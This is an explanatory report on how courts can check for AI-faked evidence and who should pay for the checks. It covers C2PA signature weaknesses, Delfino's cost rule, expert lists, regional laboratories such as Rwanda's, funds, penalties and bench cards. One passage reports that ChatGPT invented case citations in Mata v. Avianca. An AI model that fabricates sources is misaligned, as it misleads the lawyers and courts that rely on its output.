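In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the C2PA standard and several products that use it, and advised against relying on the standard for legal evidence yet. They replaced the time stamp on a signed picture, and the checking software gave no warning. They could also change the recorded location of a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, because the phone leaves the location unprotected so that owners can remove it for privacy.

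Signature checkers can also disagree. A photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checker still accepted the signature and another rejected it, and neither reported the cancellation. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presented an AI image that a public checker accepted as an unedited Pixel photograph. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that an image isn't a casual forgery, but weaker evidence that a skilled forger didn't make it.

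Signatures can also expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. In Uttar Pradesh, where a laboratory report can take two years, a signature might expire before the hearing. Google and Apple have designed their systems to avoid this. C2PA has adopted some of the researchers' other suggestions, but the April 2026 version of its standard fixed none of the remaining problems.

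Photographing a fake image on a screen is a simpler trick, because the camera adds a valid signature to the new photo. Sony cameras record depth information to distinguish a real scene from a flat image, but the check is sometimes inconclusive. Gregory notes that Apple has not disclosed whether it checks for photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) quotes developers who raised the same objection.

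### Witnesses, gatekeepers and unsigned files

A signature could endanger the person who took the picture. If a phone used the same key every time, someone could link an anonymous photograph of a soldier to a holiday picture posted under the photographer's name. C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment that the standard could cause people to lose control of personal information, according to the World Privacy Forum, a research group. To prevent such links, Google uses each certificate for only one image. Apple puts the same company signature on every picture, so an outsider cannot tell which ones came from the same phone. These protections matter most for footage from war zones, and less in a tenancy case, where the witness usually has to give her name anyway.

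Dependence on a few companies is harder to fix. C2PA decides which certificate issuers belong on its trusted list, and Apple controls its system alone. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's statement that it can revoke its approval of a single photograph or of every photograph from one sensor. Apple bases these decisions partly on evidence from an AI model whose workings it keeps secret. Gregory finds the secrecy defensible, because publishing the model would help forgers. But a witness whose genuine picture lost its approval would need a way to challenge the decision, and so would a defendant facing a picture that Apple had wrongly approved.

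Unsigned files may also come under more suspicion as signing spreads. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a photograph is fake, and that no fakes carry a valid signature. If 5 per cent of genuine photographs carry one, a missing signature raises the chance of a fake to only about 10.5 per cent, but if 90 per cent do, it raises the chance to about 53 per cent. People whose older phones cannot sign photographs would then face more suspicion, even when their photographs were genuine.

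A judge can avoid that mistake by asking what phone took the picture and how it reached the court. If the phone cannot sign pictures, or the picture came through an app that removes signatures, a missing signature is not evidence of forgery. Capra's proposed list of facts that could support a claim of AI fakery calls for similar care, because it begins with missing metadata. If judges applied that item mechanically, an opponent could meet the initial showing against most genuine files by pointing out that their metadata is missing.

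### What a court without a laboratory can use

A court can already check a file's signature if a party brings the original, and the work should take minutes. A clerk could run two free checkers, since one may miss a problem that the other reports, and save the dated results in case the certificate later expires. Open-source software can do this on the court's own computer, so nobody has to upload a child's photograph to a public website.

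If both checkers accept a camera signature, the judge has good reason to ask for specific evidence before hearing more argument about AI. The time and place still need other support, such as a message sent that evening. The result should not decide a case alone, as Golaszewski and colleagues argue. But courts accept a witness's recognition of a voice, which is also fallible, and a signature is harder for most people to fake than a voice.

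US courts could in principle accept the result without a live witness. Rules 902(13) and 902(14), which Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva mention, allow a written certification for records from an electronic process and for data copied from a device. But a qualified person has to sign the certification, so the litigant may face an expense like the one India's Part B creates, though smaller.

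If a checker finds an AI mark, the judge should ask what the AI changed and request the unedited original before treating the file as a fake. If it finds no mark, the judge should go back to asking where the file came from and who has handled it, which costs little.

The tenant's voice note would still be in dispute. It came from the sender's phone, so the tenant's phone could not have signed it when it was made, and none of the products in the table signs sound-only recordings. If someone made the note with a commercial voice generator that marks its output, and the mark survived the messaging app, a free checker might detect the mark. If the checker found no mark, that would not show that the landlord spoke the words.

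## Which ways of sharing the cost have been proposed, and would they work?

Neither a signature nor a watermark can settle a dispute like the tenant's, so someone still has to pay an examiner or do without one. Rebecca Delfino, who teaches at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, has made the most direct proposal for who should pay. A party that introduces a deepfake, or claims that the other side's evidence is one, would initially cover the costs, including the forensic work and any hearing about it. A party could avoid paying by showing both financial hardship and a good-faith basis for the claim. The judge could then charge the opponent or appoint a neutral expert at the court's expense. *Pay-to-Play* (Delfino, 2025), a law review article, presents a longer version of the proposal.

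Gizmodo's *How Do We Stop Deepfakes From Tricking Juries?* describes her earlier version, from 2024. It required the accuser to get a forensic opinion well before trial and pay for it. If the judge found that the accuser couldn't afford it, the other side paid. A poor litigant could therefore have made a baseless accusation at the opponent's expense. The good-faith condition should prevent this.

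Delfino's rule is easy to apply when a party admits using AI, as Christopher Pelkey's family did. When authenticity is disputed, the party offering the recording says it is genuine, and the judge cannot tell at the start whether it is a deepfake, so in practice the person who objects pays first. Delfino argues that her rule places responsibility on the party with the best information and control over the evidence, but that is often the party offering it. The tenant, for example, has the original message on her phone. If her landlord honestly believed it was a forgery, he would have to pay first to examine a phone he does not have.

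### Delfino's rule in three disputes

Melissa Sims, a Florida woman charged with domestic violence, said her boyfriend had scratched and punched himself and used AI to make a video of her attacking him. Judge Matthewman writes in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* that police arrested her again while she was on bail, over text messages that she said were also fake. The authorities dropped the bail accusation in early 2025, and she was acquitted of the original charge that December.

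An accused person in her position with no money could easily show hardship. Good faith is harder to define. A sworn statement that she never did what the video shows would have to be enough, because a judge who demanded evidence of a technical flaw would be asking for the result of the examination before allowing it. Judges may well ask for more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado refused to appoint a forensic expert for a plaintiff who pointed to unexplained transfers in the custody log of a video DVD and said the footage appeared to have been modified many times. The court called his claims "unadorned, conclusory assertions".

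Delfino separately told ABA Journal that the government should pay in criminal cases. That would suit an honest defendant much better than her general rule, because the defendant would not have to qualify for an exception. But if prosecutors chose the examiner or saw every result, a defendant who was unsure what an examination would reveal might be afraid to ask for one.

The expense would be small for a wealthy party that makes a false allegation. Suppose a company with $1 million at stake claims that a former employee's genuine recording is an AI fake. A $7,000 examination would cost 0.7 per cent of that sum, and the company could save several times that amount if the delay made her settle for slightly less. The company could also hire an expert who called the recording inconclusive, and Delfino's wording does not clearly require it to pay for the expert she would need to respond.

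The rule would have much more effect on a small landlord. He would need $7,000 to maintain his denial in a $3,000 claim. A liar would probably give up, but so would an honest landlord who faced a forged threat and earned too much to plead hardship.

When both parties are poor, moving the bill from one to the other achieves nothing, and the only remaining option is a neutral expert paid by the court. The Californian court in *Mendones* had no money for one. Delfino presents her rule as a way to promote fairness without universal public funding. Her rule would need less public money than paying for everyone, but perhaps not much less in an eviction court where most people on both sides are poor.

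Delfino's model is the power of California judges to make the richer spouse in a divorce pay towards the other's costs. It is a useful precedent because judges can order payment during the case, so the money arrives before the expert starts work. But divorcing couples often have income or property to divide, while the tenant has no claim on her landlord's savings until she wins. Delfino also wants Congress to amend the two statutes that limit recoverable witness fees, so that a winner could get an examiner's fee back.

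### Neutral experts on a shared list

Several courts could share a list of examiners, check their qualifications once, agree on an hourly rate and assign the next available person to each case. The parties or the public would pay, depending on the court's rules. Examiners would have less reason to please either side, and small-town judges would not have to search for an examiner themselves. French appeal courts already keep lists of approved experts, and Brazilian courts keep registers from which judges normally choose.

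American judges have had the power to appoint experts for decades but have seldom used it. Lloyd Dixon, who studied expert evidence in federal courts, found only a "miniscule number" of neutral experts, according to UPI (2002). CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* reports that Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court said this was partly because judges did not know the process and worried about taking control of the case away from the lawyers and intruding on the jury's work. A ready list of experts with a standard order attached would deal with the unfamiliarity, but not the other worries.

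Judges who appointed experts nearly always followed their findings. In 56 of the 58 cases examined by the researcher Cecil, the ruling agreed with the experts' main findings. The experts may have been right, but a poor litigant who receives an unfavourable report from a neutral examiner has very little chance of winning unless someone can find a mistake in it.

Critics also doubt that neutral experts exist. During the lawsuits over silicone breast implants, one legal analyst said that any scientist who knew the subject was already a witness for one side, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *When trial judges need a science teacher*. The problem is smaller with a single recording, because an examiner rarely cares whether a particular landlord made a threat. Examiners may still own shares in a company that sells detectors, or depend on the police for most of their work. Courts could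 require examiners to disclose these ties, and could let each side send them written questions, as Brazil does.

A list would help small courts share existing examiners, though it would not create new ones. If 20 courts each had ten doubtful recordings a year, and each recording took 20 hours to analyse, the total would be 4,000 hours, enough work for two or three full-time examiners. None of those courts alone could keep one examiner busy. At Oregon's public defence rates, the analyses would cost between $660,000 and $1.2 million a year, and a list alone would not provide that money.

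### Laboratories that serve more than the police

The Rwanda Forensic Institute, a public laboratory belonging to the Ministry of Justice, accepts work from individuals and organisations as well as the police. NATA's *The Rwanda Forensic Institute* (2024) lists audio, video and image analysis among the laboratory's services. When it opened, the laboratory charged 150,000 Rwandan francs to examine a mobile phone and 497,280 for a video, according to a price list published by the news site KT Press. At about 1,400 francs to the dollar, that is roughly $107 and $355.

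The video price, $355, is about a twentieth of what a private American examiner might charge. The institute's head said that Rwandans benefit from government subsidies, according to InyaRwanda's *Rwanda to Introduce Prenatal DNA Testing Using Advanced Technology*. But the price is still around a third of Rwanda's annual GDP per person, so a poor Rwandan would need legal aid or a fee waiver.

The laboratory has grown quickly. By July 2023 it had handled 37,363 cases and cut the usual wait from 49 days to seven, according to allAfrica. But very little of that work involved recordings. *Forensic lab services set to go digital*, in The New Times, gives an earlier breakdown of 25,000 completed cases, which included 14,600 in clinical medicine, 800 on the authenticity of documents and six on audio or video. The seven-day wait therefore doesn't show that the laboratory can analyse a cloned voice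 as quickly.

In May 2025 the justice minister told parliament that the institute would need 5.2 billion francs (about $3.7 million) in the following financial year. It also planned to spend 34.5 billion francs (about $25 million) on equipment by 2029. The New Times' *Rwanda forensic needs Rwf34.5bn to buy high-tech equipment* reports that the institute was still working towards international accreditation and needed a building seven times as large as its current one. A small country would struggle to set up a similar institute just to check a few suspected deepfakes.

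A country could instead use another country's laboratory. Rwanda has signed agreements to provide forensic services to more than ten countries, including Nigeria, South Sudan and Seychelles. A minister said that a laboratory is too expensive to decentralise but that samples can be collected in many places, according to The New Times' *Rwanda now offering forensic services to over 10 countries*. Digital files suit this arrangement even better than blood samples, because a court clerk can calculate a hash and send a recording abroad in minutes, although a phone still has to be physically transported.

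Other regions already share digital laboratories, mainly for the police.

| Laboratory | Who funded or runs it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Caribbean, based in Barbados, since 2017 | US Embassy money; the Regional Security System, a defence and policing alliance, runs it | Police and military of eight states, and sometimes other states |
| Cayman Islands, since 2019 | Cayman police, with money from Britain's National Crime Agency | Cybercrime investigators in Britain's overseas territories in the region |
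| US regional computer laboratories | The FBI | 649 law enforcement agencies, which made 7,576 requests in the 2020 financial year |

Regional Security System's *Digital Forensics Lab*, RCIPS's *New Digital Forensics Hub Opens in Cayman* (2019) and the FBI's *Regional Computer Forensics Laboratory 2020 Annual Report* show that governments can agree to share equipment and staff, and that foreign donors will pay for some of it. A donor who wants help with drug cases may be less interested in paying to check whether a tenant's voice note was made by AI.

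A defendant may also distrust a laboratory that works mostly for the state. Rwanda's laboratory is outside the police, but The New Times reports that it spent 2.3 billion francs on intelligence and counter-terrorism investigations, which would worry a lawyer defending someone accused of a security offence. Governments can reduce the risk by letting defence lawyers apply directly, not telling prosecutors about the requests, and reserving some of the laboratory's time for defence work. Houston moved its crime laboratory from the police department to a separate board in 2014. That helps with independence, but without reserved time, defence requests could still be handled last.

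### A fund paid for by AI companies or court fees

No fund of either kind seems to exist yet for suspected AI evidence. An American scheme for people injured by vaccines shows how an industry fund might work. Since 1988, a tax on vaccines has paid for their compensation. Congress set the tax at 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The scheme has paid more than $5 billion to over 10,000 people, though claims often take years.

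The vaccine fund also pays for the lawyers and experts of people whose claims fail, if they claimed in good faith and had a reasonable basis. This is close to Delfino's exception, except that the fund pays instead of an opponent who may also be poor. Checking a thousand recordings a year at $7,000 each would cost $7 million, plus administration. If the AI companies paying the levy had combined sales of $100 billion, the $7 million would be 0.007 per cent of those sales.

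AI companies could fairly object that they would be paying for fakes made with other people's software, including open models that forgers run at home without contributing anything. One answer is that motor insurance in Britain already works this way. Insured drivers pay through their premiums for a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, because the victims would otherwise get nothing. A harder objection is that a country like Rwanda has plenty of AI users but few large AI companies to tax. It could tax sales to local customers or ask for a share of an international fund, but both would need agreements that do not exist.

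Courts could raise smaller sums themselves. Several US states already add a charge to filing fees to support legal aid. An extra $2 on each of 50,000 filings would bring in $100,000, enough for 14 full analyses at private American prices or 200 short checks at $500 each.

A flat charge costs a cleaner claiming unpaid wages as much as it costs a bank. Courts could exempt anyone whose filing fee they already waive, and charge more to companies that file hundreds of debt claims a year. The judge would still have to require an initial showing before spending money from either kind of fund.

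### Making liars pay

Penalties look cheap because the court needs no laboratory and the wrongdoer pays. Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, wants severe sanctions for anyone who knowingly, recklessly or "cavalierly" offers fabricated AI evidence, including people without lawyers. He would also require parties to raise any claim that evidence is fake before trial, so that a judge could keep baseless claims from the jury.

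Courts already have much of the power they need. In *Mendones*, the judge relied on an existing California law under which people who file papers certify that they have supporting evidence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Navigating Deepfakes in Litigation, Arbitration and Mediation*. In England, a court can imprison a party for up to two years for contempt over a falsified document backed by a signed statement of truth. Norfolk Chamber's *Keeping it AI-uthentic in court* adds that fraud charges can carry up to ten years in prison.

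Under rule 32.19, England also treats a party who receives a document during disclosure as having accepted that it is authentic, unless the party gives notice in time. The New Law Journal reports advice that litigators use this procedure to challenge suspect documents. A notice costs almost nothing to send and makes the other side prepare its proof, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know that the deadline exists.

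A penalty can deter lying only if someone discovers the lies. If a false denial leads the tenant to settle her $3,000 claim for half, it saves the landlord $1,500. If courts catch one such lie in ten, and he loses the saving when they do, the penalty has to exceed $13,500 to make lying unprofitable. Few judges would impose that in a $3,000 dispute. Smaller penalties could work if courts caught more lies, but somebody would have to pay for more examinations.

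Experience with fines for invented case citations is not very encouraging. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judges have punished many others since, and Matthewman was still calling the problem an epidemic in 2026. There might have been more invented cases without the fines. But an invented case is far easier to catch than a well-made voice clone, because a judge can check in a minute whether a case exists.

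Harsh penalties could also frighten honest people. A father who trusts a free detector and accuses his former wife of forging a photograph may be wrong without lying, but the word "cavalierly" is vague enough to cover him. Judges could punish only people who knew the truth or ignored an obvious warning. When judges order payment, the money should go to the person who had to answer the false claim, since a fine paid to the state does not help that person pay the examiner.

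### Cheap checks first

The short guide for judges from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute consists of two bench cards, which are summaries a judge can use during a hearing. One covers evidence that a party admits was made or changed by AI. The other covers suspected fakes, and Thomson Reuters gives fabricated receipts and altered photographs as examples. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* recommends considering a neutral expert if the questions on the cards do not settle the matter.

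The parties mainly spend time finding the original file and explaining how they got it, and the judge spends time on the hearing. If the hearing is well before trial, the parties still have time to find an examiner if the questions don't settle the matter.

Judges at a July 2025 meeting at Northwestern University stressed that they should not have to detect deepfakes themselves, according to the Roberta Buffett Institute's *Authenticity in Courts* (2025). The cards are largely consistent with that, because a judge can ask who sent a file without knowing how to spot a fake. No one seems to have published a study of whether judges who use the cards make fewer mistakes.

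A careful forger would probably get past a few questions from a judge, and NCSC's *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that future fakes will be less obvious than the one in *Mendones*. But the judge would still catch careless forgers, and could save the examiner's fee for cases where an examination might change the result.

Free software could also serve as a first check. In November 2025 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR announced C$700,000 over two years for a team building an open-source tool for courts and people without lawyers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Maura Grossman, one of the team's leaders, wants a tool "that knows when it's not sure about its output". She told iNFOnews that many commercial tools are opaque, unreliable and biased against non-native English speakers.

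The grant is worth about US$500,000, or the price of some 70 private analyses, and any number of courts could use the resulting tool. The team thinks a tool that gets even 50 to 70 per cent of the way would be a great help. Whether it would be depends on how often it wrongly flags genuine files and who updates it after the two years. The performance of existing tools is a reason not to rush. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that researchers at Northwestern had tested four well-known detectors and found that they labelled between 71 and 99 per cent of fake videos as real.

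Drug testing has long used cheap checks before expensive ones. Under Rwanda's opening price list, a first cannabis test cost 1,030 francs and the full version cost 3,092. But in Harris County, Texas, more than 100 people pleaded guilty to drug offences, often after a cheap roadside test, before a laboratory found that they had no illegal drugs. Some had accepted a plea because they could not manage the wait in jail. A court that uses an AI detector should therefore make sure that the accused person's lawyer knows, before any plea, that a flag is only a reason to check further.

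### For a court with no laboratory and little money

The table is for a court that has a small budget and can change its own routines, but cannot change the law or hire an examiner.

| Proposal | What could start within a year | What needs legislation or a formal rule | What needs outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench cards and early hearings | Everything | Nothing in most places | Nothing, apart from perhaps some training |
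| Penalties | Use of existing powers, with a clear warning to the parties | New offences or larger fines | Examinations to discover the lies |
| Shared expert list | A list and an agreed rate, if nearby courts cooperate | Power to charge the parties, where judges lack it | Fees when neither side can pay |
| Delfino's rule | Cost orders that judges can already make | A general duty to pay first, and recovery of experts' fees | Neutral experts when both sides are poor |
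| Regional laboratory | A trial agreement with an existing laboratory | A right for the defence to use it privately | Equipment, staff and subsidised fees |
| Industry or court-fee fund | Design and a cost estimate | The levy or fee itself | For an industry fund, the companies' contributions |

Suppose this court has $20,000 a year for checking and receives 60 claims of AI fakery. It settles 40 of them using the questions on the bench card. For each of the other 20, it pays an examiner $500 for a short letter, which costs $10,000 in total. The remaining $10,000 covers one full analysis at $7,000 and about eight hours of the examiner's time to answer the parties' questions. If three of the 20 letters are inconclusive, the judge would have to choose which case gets the full analysis, and the other two would go to judgment without one. The judge might reasonably put the risk of losing a child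 or a home ahead of a dispute over $3,000, and the tenant would then again have to manage without an examiner.
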